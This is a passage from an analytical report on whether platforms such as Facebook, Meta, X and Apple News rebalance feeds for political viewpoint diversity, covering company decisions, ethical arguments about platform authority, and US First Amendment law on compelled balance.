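Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, responded in *Investments to Fight Polarization* a day after the Journal published its story. He complained that the reporters had used "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that the company didn't care, and listed what it had done instead. Facebook had moved posts from friends and family above news, reduced clickbait and misleading links, restricted recommendations of groups that repeatedly broke its rules, removed hate speech, and demoted posts that its fact-checking partners rated false. He wrote that some of this came "at the expense of revenues" but gave no amounts.

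Most of these measures deal with false or rule-breaking material, and none aims to widen the range of political views a person sees. The shift towards friends and family could even narrow it, since a user whose friends all agree would see less from anyone else. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) reports that Zuckerberg justified the shift partly by citing research on users' well-being, and that the Journal later disputed whether it had worked as he described.

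Rosen conceded that Facebook had decided against some initiatives, but he did not address the 80 percent cut or Kaplan's reported objections. He described "Eat Your Veggies" as a response to critics who thought technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products. Shepard's account differs, but both could be true, since a review by lawyers and policy staff would serve either purpose.

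### Evening out the losses of left and right

*Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (Mother Jones, 2020) quotes an October 2020 Journal report of a more direct political adjustment. In late 2017 Facebook was changing its ranking to reduce political news, and policy executives worried that right-wing sites such as the Daily Wire would lose the most. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers then redesigned the change so that left-leaning sites, including Mother Jones, lost more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved the redesign.

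A Facebook spokesman replied that the company "did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers", and Business Insider received the same statement. This does not rule out that engineers set out to even the losses between left-leaning and right-leaning sites as groups. Staff at Mother Jones recall a broader assurance from Facebook executives, who told them in meetings in 2017 and 2018 that the changes would not favour or disfavour any individual publisher or class of publisher.

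Mother Jones estimated its loss at $400,000 to $600,000 a year, but that figure can't isolate the redesign's effect, because Facebook was also cutting political news for everyone and in 2018 moved news in general below posts from friends and family. The magazine also had a stake in the estimate and was asking readers for money on the same page. The evidence for the redesign comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, and no published document confirms it.

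If those sources are right, Facebook did rebalance in 2017, and its target was equal damage to publishers on each side. That differs from any target a company might set for a user's feed, because both sides can lose the same share of their traffic while every reader's mix of left and right stays as lopsided as before. Facebook's objection to taking politics into account also seems to have been selective, since it had to know which way sites leaned to even out the losses.

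### Twitter's alternative viewpoints

In August 2018, Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the Washington Post that he was experimenting with features that would promote alternative viewpoints in the timeline, which he hoped would counter misinformation and reduce echo chambers (*CEO says he's rethinking the core of how Twitter works*, Daily Herald). He was also willing to redesign the "like" button and the display of follower counts. He argued that such features "express a point of view of what we want people to do", and he no longer thought that point of view was correct.

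Dorsey said the obstacle was money. Twitter had fewer resources than Facebook or Google, so choosing one project meant giving up another. He also had reasons to sound open to reform that week. Twitter had just suspended the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones for seven days, after declining to act when other platforms did. Dorsey was in Washington, where he had spent the summer meeting members of Congress who wanted regulation and conservatives who believed Twitter was biased against them. A Senate hearing was due in September.

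Columbia Journalism Review's *Why we shouldn't take Jack Dorsey seriously* (2018) treated his promises with suspicion. In January 2019, a HuffPost interviewer who wanted above all to get specifics from Dorsey wrote that he still talked about reducing echo chambers in almost every interview. The interviews show what he said he wanted, but they contain no design, test result or decision to stop, so any motive for dropping the idea is guesswork. The backlash that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans on Twitter in a 2018 study would have been a good reason for caution, but nothing shows that it influenced Dorsey.

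### Meta turns politics down, then up

Facebook began reducing political content in February 2021, five weeks after a crowd stormed the United States Capitol. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, did not mention the riot. The reason they gave was feedback from users. Meta kept updating their announcement, and with its later statements it gives this sequence:

| Date | What Meta did | Its explanation |
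|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Began showing less political content to a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States | People don't want politics to take over their feeds |
| August 2021 | Planned tests in four more countries and gave predicted comments and shares less weight on political posts | Other signals are a better guide to what people value |
| July 2022 | Applied the lower weights worldwide | Tests showed that they reduced political content |
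| September 2024 | Began rolling out a Facebook setting for political content | People can adjust the amount |
| January 2025 | Began phasing political content back in | People want to see it again |
| September 2025 | Restated its policy of treating political content more like other content | Meta doesn't want to come between people and posts they may value |

Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reports that Meta stopped proactively recommending political content in early 2024.

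Lowering the weight on comments and shares removes the advantage of posts that start arguments, whichever side they come from. But the first tests were not fully neutral, because Meta exempted official government agencies. A ministry's post about its new policy would have kept its reach, while a newspaper's criticism of the policy could have lost some. Meta also warned publishers that the changes would affect public-affairs content more broadly and might reduce their traffic.

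Meta cited users' wishes both when it reduced political content and when it restored it. Its updates describe survey results without giving figures, and Daring Fireball (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's entire case for the reversal: "We're getting feedback that people want to see this content again". Users' tastes may have changed between 2021 and 2025. Or most users may have wanted less politics while a minority wanted more, so that reducing it for everyone suited the majority and annoyed the minority. Meta's switch to what it called a more personalised approach would fit the second explanation. But the only result it announced from years of testing was that the reduction had worked.

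The evidence of a political motive is stronger for 2025 than for 2021. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, reports that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst for a set of policy changes at Meta. Those changes also included ending the fact-checking programme and loosening the hate speech rules, so his remark doesn't show how much the elections influenced the return of political posts in particular. For 2021, the only evidence of a link to the Capitol riot is the timing.

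Meta's current policy sets no target for the mix of left and right. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, Facebook, Instagram and Threads may recommend political posts from accounts a person doesn't follow, and users can adjust how much they see. When Facebook's setting first appeared in September 2024, people could change the default to see more political content, but by May 2025 they had to turn the default off to see less. Because the system now uses personal signals to choose political posts, as it does for other posts, someone who reacts only to one side may see more politics without seeing a wider range of views.

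The people responsible for Meta's relations with politicians have since changed. In October 2026 Kaplan announced that he was leaving. *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta* (Newton, 2026) credits him with a leading role in pushing the company to the right. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that the announcement came just before elections in which forecasters expected Democratic gains, with more scrutiny of technology companies to follow. By 1 November Meta had hired executives with ties to both parties (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta hires bipartisan political team*). These moves show that Meta was preparing for a change of power in Washington, but they aren't evidence of any change in ranking.

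### X: the owner's posts and the published code

X has been accused of something different, using its ranking to favour its owner. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, journalists reported that it was boosting his posts. Twitter published part of its ranking code the next month. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hamburg media institute Leibniz-HBI, writes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, along with measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. He says only that these could have influenced users' feeds.

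The two findings deserve different weight. Measuring how each party's posts perform changes nobody's feed, and a company would need to do it to check its platform for an overall tilt. A preference for one author's posts does change feeds, and when that author campaigns for a party, the preference pushes every user in the same direction. This happens whether he wanted political influence or just a larger audience, and it isn't clear from the code which he wanted.

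The 2023 code also favored paying subscribers, for a more plainly commercial reason. It multiplied the scores of their posts by two to four, although the Knight First Amendment Institute cautions that this doesn't mean two to four times the reach. If people on one side were more likely to subscribe, the boost would have tilted the feed toward that side as a side effect of selling subscriptions.

Musk presented publishing the code as a way to earn trust. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Musk promised regular updates, but X let the code go stale, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). X released a new version in January 2026, while facing a fine over transparency. TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine* noted the timing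 but did not claim to know the reason for the release.

Outsiders learned less from the January release than from the 2023 one. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called it "redacted". X had withheld the weights "for security reasons" and left out the training data and the trained model. Without the model, nobody could reproduce the feed. Wiedemann thinks this matters politically, because a preference that engineers once had to write into the code can now arise in training. He believes populist and right-wing posters provoke a disproportionate share of reactions, so Musk would get the slant he wants without asking for it. The argument is plausible, but it fits a company with no political aim equally well, as does Quattrociocchi's explanation of the 2023 feed.

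In August 2026 X published the weights after all, in a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It also began testing the tool that shows frequent posters any labels limiting their visibility. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said he wanted critics to audit the code and help build a system that people trust and find fair. Pensler saw the release as a response to growing criticism of misinformation and of the feed's opaque influence on users. In September X started telling users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility. Washenko (2026) observed in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that this could head off claims of shadowbanning (secretly limiting someone's reach).

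All of this concerns fairness to authors. A person who suspects X of hiding their posts can now look for a label, but the tool doesn't show readers what share of the political posts in their feed comes from each side. X's published approach sets no target for exposure diversity. X also keeps changing its formula. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. These could make infuriating posts less prominent, and so change the political mix, without X describing the change as rebalancing.

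### Which motives fit the record

Companies hesitate to start rebalancing because they could lose money. CSMaP gives the usual reasoning that engaging posts keep people logged in, and people who stay see more advertisements. Common Ground's staff expected their ideas to reduce engagement, and later experiments suggest that their expectation was reasonable, since most of the altered rankings reduced time spent on Facebook. But the reported objections to Sparing Sharing were about fairness to active users and publishers, not lost growth. In 2021, Meta voluntarily gave up some engagement on political posts, though the loss was limited because it put politics at about 3 percent of what people saw on Facebook. Some users may even have stayed longer when they saw less politics, so the motive is hard to test, because a wish to keep users could explain both why Meta reduced political content and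 why it later brought it back.

Advertisers might well prefer a calmer feed, but their influence on Common Ground, Dorsey's plans and Meta's reversal is inferred from the business model. Nobody quoted on these cases gives advertisers' preferences as a reason.

Concern for its reputation first pushed Facebook toward rebalancing and later away from it. Pariser, who had talked to Facebook officials about polarization, remembered a sincere period of soul-searching after the 2016 election. He said it began to fade in 2018, when Facebook disclosed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Employees concluded that the media would hate them whatever they did. Staff wrote in a presentation that summer, "People don't trust us." The Common Ground team had wanted academics and nonprofits to lend its changes credibility, but their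 support became harder to get just as the team needed it.

Individual executives had a great deal of influence over these projects. Common Ground depended on Cox and did not outlast him, while Kaplan could hold up a project by objecting to it. Zuckerberg settled the argument over Sparing Sharing in one short meeting. He may have thought the remedy unnecessary. People who heard him in private said he believed social media bore little responsibility for polarization, and in a 2019 speech he argued that "You can't impose tolerance top-down". If he sincerely believed that, he didn't need a commercial or political motive to drop a project. Musk's control of X is just as direct, but there is less evidence about his reasons, mostly his public statements and what others infer from the code.

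The best evidence that Facebook feared politicians comes from Uribe. He told the Journal that proposals like his fell harder on conservatives in the United States, but that the opposite was true in other countries. He left because he was frustrated that executives focused so narrowly on American politics. If they had objected to unequal effects on principle, they would have considered the effects in every country. Their focus on the American ones makes more sense if the company was worried about politicians in Washington. Uribe was defending his own proposal, so his account isn't impartial, but it fits Kaplan's job and Zuckerberg's later remark about elections.

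The timing of Facebook's decisions is weaker evidence than it seems that the company was trying to please the party in power. Facebook protected conservative publishers while Republicans held the White House and Congress, cut political content weeks after Democrats took over both, and restored it as Donald Trump returned to office. But federal elections come every two years, so any decision falls within about a year of one. It is also not obvious that restoring political content pleases Republicans. It would if the political posts that spread best on Facebook were mostly conservative, but Meta's announcements do not show whether they are.

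## Should a company make this choice at all?

Even if an executive's only aim in rebalancing were a less hostile public, people could still ask why a company should decide how much of each political side millions of users see. Supporters answer that the company's ranking already influences this, that nobody else can act on the same scale, and that newspaper editors have always selected views for their readers. Opponents object that the company has no public mandate, that it would override people's choices for their own good, and that it could influence elections without anyone noticing. They also worry about mistakes repeated across millions of feeds, a narrower range of acceptable opinion, and what a later owner or government might do with the system.

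### Every ranking rewards something

A company that declines to rebalance still ranks posts, and every ranking rewards some kind of behaviour. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, argues that the effect on people who write posts matters even more than the effect on readers. Attention brings money, status and votes, so politicians and journalists learn to produce whatever the ranking promotes. Engagement ranking often promotes divisive material, and a company that leaves the formula alone keeps the incentive to produce it. The advocacy group Public Knowledge repeats Pariser's complaint that users never agreed to this filtering and can't see what it leaves out.

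These are good replies to anyone who thinks an untouched feed is neutral, but they don't justify any particular correction. A company could defend equal shares of left and right, shares in proportion to votes, or a feed slanted towards its owner's party by saying that no neutral feed exists. Ovadya tries to justify one kind of correction by suggesting that the "most neutral" option is a feed that doesn't add to division, which would need some bridging. But people who think a society needs more confrontation would reject low division as the test of neutrality.

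Some feeds also require fewer judgments from the company than others. In *Lecture II*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) grants that a chronological feed has a moral advantage because nobody at the company decides which posts deserve attention, so nobody sets themselves above the users. Lazar still rejects it because users then have to do all the filtering, and the platform can no longer hold back abusive posts or draw many people's attention to a shared problem. Someone who cared more about equality between company and user could accept those drawbacks and keep the chronological feed.

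The case for a correction therefore has to rest on what it achieves, and the measured benefits so far are small. Lazar suggests aiming for things people value whatever their politics, such as honest information, freedom from abuse and the ability to hold powerful people to account. That favours demoting threats over setting a party quota. Lazar admits that people will disagree about what counts as deception or manipulation, and thinks only democratic approval can settle it.

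### What only the company can do

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge partly contradicts the claim that only companies can act. Stray and colleagues used an extension to change feeds on three platforms they didn't run, with every participant's consent. But the extension reached only people whom survey companies had recruited. Outsiders can change feeds only for people who volunteer, which excludes most of those who enjoy a hostile feed.

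Ovadya makes a similar argument about letting each user choose a ranking. A politician who gains from insulting opponents will continue as long as enough users keep a feed that rewards insults. Changing that incentive means changing the feeds of nearly all users, which only the platform can do.

But that argument is about who can carry out a change, and someone else could still choose it. A company can build and run a ranking that its users, a court or an elected body has asked for. Stray makes the same distinction. He wants platforms to act, but he told Hendrix (2021), in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, that a small number of executives and engineers should not be making these choices.

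### How far a feed resembles a newspaper

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, defends the newspaper comparison in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power* (2025). He argues that because the First Amendment sharply limits the government's power to restrict misinformation, readers depend on private editors to screen it out. A magazine may present a conservative view or a liberal one, and an online moderator may remove vulgar posts to keep a discussion useful. Volokh thinks the Supreme Court was right to treat social media feeds similarly in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

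A legal right to select views doesn't make every selection wise or fair. The comparison between platforms and publishers is also weaker than it looks. An earlier paper, which Volokh co-wrote and Google paid for, likened search engines to publishers because both convey information and decide how to rank and organise it. In *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*, Whitney (2018) replies that a grocery store does this too when it puts some brands at eye level and sweets near the till, and few people would call its manager an editor. Comparing platforms to law schools gives the opposite result. When American law schools objected to a requirement to give military recruiters equal access to students, the Supreme Court held that the schools were not speaking when they hosted recruiters.

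A newspaper's selection of stories is probably acceptable because readers can see the paper's slant, the paper answers for what it prints, and anyone who dislikes it can buy another. Each of these conditions is harder to meet on a platform.

**Personalisation.** A newspaper's readers all get the same front page, so a rival or a politician can point to it and complain. Users of a platform don't see each other's feeds, and researchers have had to collect thousands of them to measure a tilt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wondered whether the First Amendment fully protects an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* replies that such a prediction is still an opinion. According to JOLT Digest, Illinois argued in a lawsuit against TikTok that TikTok's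 recommender expresses nothing because it pursues engagement regardless of subject matter. Deliberate rebalancing is closer to editing than engagement ranking is, because the company has its own view that users should see more of the other side.

**Opacity.** Newspapers generally stand behind their content, but Whitney argues that Google, Facebook and Twitter have presented themselves to the public differently. In a passage that the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* quotes, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that anyone who exercises editorial discretion "accepts reputational and legal responsibility" for the result. A company that secretly rebalances the feed while telling users that it reflects their interests takes an editor's freedom without the responsibility. *Machine Manipulation* adds that a company gives up some control when it lets an AI system make the selections. Publishing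 its target for the balance of views would partly address the problem, because critics could then hold the company to it.

**Concentration.** Leaving a platform is harder than changing newspapers, because people usually leave their contacts behind. IT for Change notes that a few businesses control most recommender systems and may have no interest in democratic goals. Such concentration isn't entirely new, since many cities had only one daily paper. Volokh thinks editorial freedom holds even for very influential companies, but he allows that there might be room for narrow laws limiting a technology company's ability to sway an election.

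Public Knowledge prefers a comparison with broadcasting. In 1960 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio and television, told stations to find out what their communities needed and plan programmes to meet those needs. Later rules made cable companies carry local stations, and local authorities could require channels for public and educational use. These duties are a better precedent for widening what people see, but a public agency imposed them, so they support a public rule about exposure diversity more than a company's freedom to invent one.

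The newspaper comparison therefore supports a company that rebalances openly, according to a stated view, in a market where users can leave, but it gives much less support to a dominant platform that rebalances quietly.

### Who gave the company the right?

Lazar asks what people who hold power over others use it for, whether they have the authority to use it, and how they use it. A company could pursue a good purpose and still fail on authority and procedure. Its executives answer to shareholders, and Lazar thinks the advisory councils some platforms have set up lack democratic authority too. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that platform design is a form of governance and should face the same limits as other governance.

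Nobody voted for engagement ranking either, and Ovadya argues that it has no better claim than bridging to be the starting point. Ovadya adds that waiting for public approval before changing anything favours the status quo. That is fair, but political rebalancing also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that adjusts how much voters see of each party is adjusting what they know about the people who will regulate and tax it. Elected politicians have a conflict of interest too, and Ovadya compares giving them control over attention to letting incumbents write the rules on campaign money.

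Another objection is paternalism, which Joel Kaplan raised inside Facebook. Hendrix put it to Stray as a fear of an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray answered that the freedom to read anything is one value among several, that people also want their democracy to work, and that schools and public health campaigns influence people too. However, those institutions usually answer to a government that voters can remove.

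Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and a company could claim to be doing something milder. Ovadya points out that most people don't "want to want" addiction, so their clicks may misrepresent what they would choose on reflection. Lazar adds that platforms help form the preferences they then satisfy. Both points weaken the idea that engagement shows what users want. But a company could also use them to dismiss any complaint as not reflecting users' real wishes.

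A company might instead rebalance for other people's sake, because a less hostile electorate benefits everyone. The charge of paternalism would then no longer apply, but the company would be asking users to give something up for a public benefit. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, users became slightly less polarized but also reported slightly worse experiences, so they would have had some reason to object if nobody had asked them. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) proposes involving the people a recommender affects in its design and evaluation, but acknowledges that sharing power can conflict with a company's financial incentives.

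### Elections, repeated mistakes and the mainstream

Newspapers endorse candidates in print, but a platform could favor a candidate through its ranking without the public seeing it. A small effect could matter in a close race, because the margin moves by one percentage point if one voter in 200 switches sides. No experiment has shown that rebalancing changes votes, and X's algorithm did not change party identification when Gauthier and colleagues turned it on. But three quarters of the participants in Piccardi's experiment noticed no change in their feeds, so users probably wouldn't notice if a company tried to sway an election. Any secret ranking change carries this risk, and a public rebalancing policy could reduce it by giving auditors a target to check.

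Scale also multiplies mistakes. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that appeared in participants' feeds over six months. A classifier that misjudged one in a hundred would have made almost two million errors in the feeds of fewer than 20,000 people. A bad editor affects one newspaper, and rival papers make different mistakes, but a platform's error can reach all its users at once. Stray told Hendrix that a rule designed for American politics may make no sense in Azerbaijan, where people trust different sources and fight over different issues. Ovadya notes that software often handles local languages worst in the regions where recommendations do the most harm.

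Engagement ranking repeats its errors just as widely, and a platform can at least test a change on a few users and reverse it. Lazar thinks this ability to experiment is a serious advantage. Testing works for errors that show up quickly, but a short test would miss slow effects, such as campaigners gradually changing how they write to suit a classifier.

Stray gives the example of Facebook showing news only from the ten leading journalism organisations. Accuracy would probably improve, but most of those outlets lean left by American standards, so conservatives would lose many of their sources, and users would no longer see small publishers of any kind. This worry about favouring the mainstream is harder to apply to engagement ranking, which will spread an unknown writer's post if enough people react to it.

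Bridging can favour accepted opinion too. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, warn that left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that a post expressing it could win approval from both. They also concede that bridging might mostly promote cat videos. The FCC had a similar worry in 1960, that radio stations would air only bland programmes unless they had some incentive to serve minority tastes. This objection is strongest against a list of approved outlets, which entrenches the mainstream most, and weakest against a guaranteed minimum for minority views.

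### What the next owner inherits

Ovadya and Thorburn accept that a technology that can improve political conflict could also make it worse. A company might build a careful system for balance, and a new owner could then reverse its settings.

An owner who wants to favour a party can already do so with the ordinary ranking weights. Rebalancing would add political labels for sources and perhaps for users, staff who have practised shifting the mix, and a respectable explanation for doing it. The labels are probably the most dangerous part, because an owner could use them to send different material to undecided voters in one state. That is hard to do with a rule that demotes threats from anybody. The risk from bridging is somewhere in between, since it needs no party labels but still estimates which camp each rater belongs to.

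Governments can use the controls as well. Whitney describes a lawsuit against Baidu, the dominant Chinese search engine, by New York residents who promoted democracy in China. They alleged that Baidu had removed their websites from its results in the United States at the Chinese government's request. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2014 because it considered Baidu's choices comparable to a newspaper editor's. The court did not address the claim about the government or test whether it was true. The case shows that the newspaper comparison can protect a company even when it is accused of removing content for a government.

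### Could less hostility mean less democracy?

Austin Clyde, then a research fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, objected to the aim of Ovadya's first version of the bridging proposal, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). In his reply, *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), Clyde agrees that engagement ranking serves democracy badly, but he has doubts about replacing it with a measure of how well a post bridges divisions.

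Clyde compares such a ranking with mini-publics, in which a representative group of citizens spends a few days discussing an issue with help from moderators and experts. Participants often become less polarized. Clyde thinks mini-publics are valuable because participants leave with opinions they have examined and can stand behind. A ranking might reduce polarization just as much in people who are only scrolling and have done none of that reasoning.

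Clyde also fears that a company pushing hard for a high bridging score would come to treat disagreement as a fault. Climate campaigners, for instance, might have to soften alarming news to keep their reach. He thinks extremes are sometimes necessary to move a society forward, and that people have a right to dissent regardless of how it affects a polarization score.

Replying in his May 2022 report, Ovadya conceded that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism, and he called for research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. In their later paper, Ovadya and Thorburn insist that bridging doesn't mean moving everyone to the centre. People can approve of a post from across a divide without agreeing with it. For example, an opponent of gun control might find an argument for it fair and remain opposed.

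Stray had reached a similar position through the work of professional peacebuilders. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), he suggests that recommenders may have to include polarization measures in what they optimise, so that they don't create conflict as a side effect. He told Hendrix that conflict resolution tries to end a conflict, while conflict transformation tries to change how people conduct it. In a good argument, he said, people come to understand where they disagree and keep their respect for each other. When Hendrix raised the objection that talk of polarization can distract from racial injustice, Stray answered that a peace which leaves injustices in place won't last.

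He and two co-authors developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*. They argue that a platform should make constructive conflict more rewarding. It should not judge which side is right, and it should not suppress all conflict, which they call "authoritarian pacification". In their view, conflict turns destructive when people stop recognising their opponents' humanity or dignity.

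This answer is convincing about the aim but less so about what a ranking would do, because a company has to turn "constructive" into something a computer can score. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging put better-quality sites at the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. Clyde had predicted something close to this, and Thorburn himself advocates bridging.

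Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account, for example by comparing articles about abortion only with each other, so that recipes don't displace them all. This would keep the topic in people's feeds, but the mild article would still rank above the blunt one, so it wouldn't help Clyde's climate campaigner. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, build models to identify controversial posts whose discussions stay respectful. This approach rewards disagreement directly, though a polite post might score badly if opponents answered it with abuse.

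The choice of what to demote matters just as much. One of the two rankers with a significant effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge demoted moral outrage along with insults and threats. A rule against threats would have little effect on most protest movements, but a rule against moral outrage could bury a campaigner's account of a police beating. Lower hostility isn't always an improvement. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

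### Offering, defaulting and changing without notice

Many of these objections depend on how a company intervenes. It can offer another view without changing the feed, for instance by showing related articles under a post. It can change the default feed, tell users, and let them switch back. Or it can change everyone's feed without telling them.

| Objection | Offering a view | Changing a default openly | Changing feeds without notice |
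|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | Weak, since the user decides | Moderate, since many people never touch the settings | Strong |
| Paternalism | Weak | Moderate, since users can switch back | Strong |
| Covert influence on elections | Weak if the company labels the offer | Weak if it publishes the details | Strong |
| Repeated mistakes | Affect mainly people who accept the offer | Affect most users, who can complain | Affect everyone, and few people know what to complain about |
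| Entrenching the mainstream | Applies, because someone selects the offers | Applies more widely | Applies to everyone |
| Misuse by a later owner | Limited | Serious, but users may see the settings change | Most serious |

Community Notes, for example, offers a view and leaves the original post in place. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that the method works at scale without overt discretion by the platform or a government, because volunteers with different viewpoints choose the notes. X still has some discretion because it sets the formula and the threshold a note must reach, though its discretion is smaller and less visible.

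Offering users a change instead of imposing it may keep most of the benefit. Levy's offer of subscriptions to opposing outlets reduced hostility about as much as the five rankers that Stray and colleagues imposed did on average. The comparison is loose because the studies measured polarization differently and the rankers worked only on desktop computers. Still, there is no good evidence yet that a company has to override its users to get an effect of this size.

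Ovadya's argument for going further is about incentives. If only a minority accepts the offer, a politician who thrives on insults loses little. A new default could reach enough people to change what is worth posting, so Ovadya wants bridging to be the default, though he would let a representative group of citizens overrule it. A default that users can leave keeps most of that reach and lets anyone who objects opt out, so it is easier to defend than a compulsory change.

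A company can tell users about a change without giving them a choice. Facebook announced its 2021 tests of a feed with less politics, so the tests weren't secret, but more than three years passed before users began to get a setting for adjusting how much political content they saw.

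## Can the United States government press platforms to balance viewpoints?

American officials cannot order a private company to balance the political views it shows people, at least where the company selects the material by its own standards. They have more room to press for balance indirectly, by criticising a company in public or enforcing laws against misleading customers. In 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, used those laws to challenge Apple over the news stories it promotes. Companies remain free to rebalance voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private business.

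### Broadcasters, newspapers and feeds

The nearest American precedent for compulsory balance is the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 1949 for radio and television. It required stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing sides a reasonable hearing, though not equal time. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), reasoning that the government could attach duties to a broadcast licence because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The commission abandoned the doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, since stations that covered fewer of them had fewer complaints to answer. A platform with a similar duty could also comply by showing everyone less politics.

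The Court had meanwhile reached the opposite result for newspapers. A Florida law entitled candidates to free space to answer a newspaper's attacks. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature in 1972, claimed that space from the Miami Herald, and the paper refused. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), all nine justices sided with the paper. Supporters of the law had argued that a handful of owners controlled the news and that ordinary people could no longer start a rival paper. Critics now make a similar argument about platforms. Chief Justice Warren Burger allowed that the argument might have merit, but he held that the government could not solve the problem by telling editors what to print.

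In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate political speech. The Texas law forbade platforms to "censor" people for their viewpoint, which it defined to include making a post less visible. Two trade associations, NetChoice and CCIA, sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as private messages.

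Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained, for the majority, how the First Amendment applies to a feed like Facebook's. A platform that uses its own standards to decide which posts to include, and in what order, is doing what the Miami Herald's editors did. Texas had openly said it wanted to correct the mix of views on the platforms. Kagan replied that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". She left the government other ways to protect people's access to many sources, such as competition law.

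The Texas law would also have made rebalancing harder, because a requirement to treat every viewpoint alike rules out many ways of giving each reader a balanced mix. For example, a platform that demoted conservative posts in a conservative's feed to make room for liberal ones would be making posts less visible because of their viewpoint.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. Kagan's opinion in *Moody* addressed feeds in which the company applies its own content standards, such as a rule against hate speech, and a footnote set aside feeds driven only by user behavior. Justice Barrett raised doubts about protecting behavior-driven feeds in her concurrence. Most large feeds apply content standards and also respond to user behavior. X, for example, filters out violent posts but scores the rest mainly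 by predicted reactions, so a state could argue that the First Amendment covers the filtering and not the scoring. If courts agreed, a company that deliberately corrected its feed for political balance would have firmer protection than one that ranked only by engagement.

The lower courts are still considering the two laws. Techdirt's *ccia* page reports that in June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked Florida's law five years earlier, refused to rule for either side without a trial. He refused even though he considered the law "literally impossible" to obey.

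### What the Media Research Center counted

Apple News, which Apple installs on its devices, combines a personalised feed with top stories chosen by Apple's editors. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative media watchdog, examined the stories featured in the app's morning slots in January 2026. According to Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator's letter to Apple about the study, 440 of about 620 stories came from left-leaning outlets, none from right-leaning ones, and the rest from the centre. The MRC used slant scores from AllSides, which had no part in the study. The director of AllSides' ratings said she was "not surprised at all".

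*MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026), published on the MRC's own news site, reports that for 99 days Apple News's morning editions carried 1,379 stories from left-leaning sources and none from right-leaning ones. Over 12 months, the MRC counted 4,832 left-leaning stories and 81 right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 60 to 1.

Luck doesn't explain the January figure. If only one eligible story in a hundred came from a right-leaning outlet and Apple picked at random, the chance of finding none among 620 would be 0.99 to the power of 620, or about 1 in 500. If five in a hundred did, the chance would be practically zero. But editors don't pick at random, and the calculation doesn't show why they chose as they did. They may dislike conservative outlets, prefer organisations with many reporters, or doubt the accuracy of particular sources. Crosby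 and Sims (2026) point out in *Apple AI will promote far-right propaganda* that Apple has a published standard on accuracy, which says Apple News is "not intended" for outlets that publish factual inaccuracies or ignore accepted journalistic standards.

Critics object first to what the MRC measured. The law firm FKKS notes that Apple News carries and features Fox News, that a reader's activity affects what the app shows, and that readers can choose their outlets. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) argues that the MRC misunderstands the service and that the MRC's own methods create the problem it complains about. A count of morning slots does not measure how much conservative news Apple's customers see in a day.

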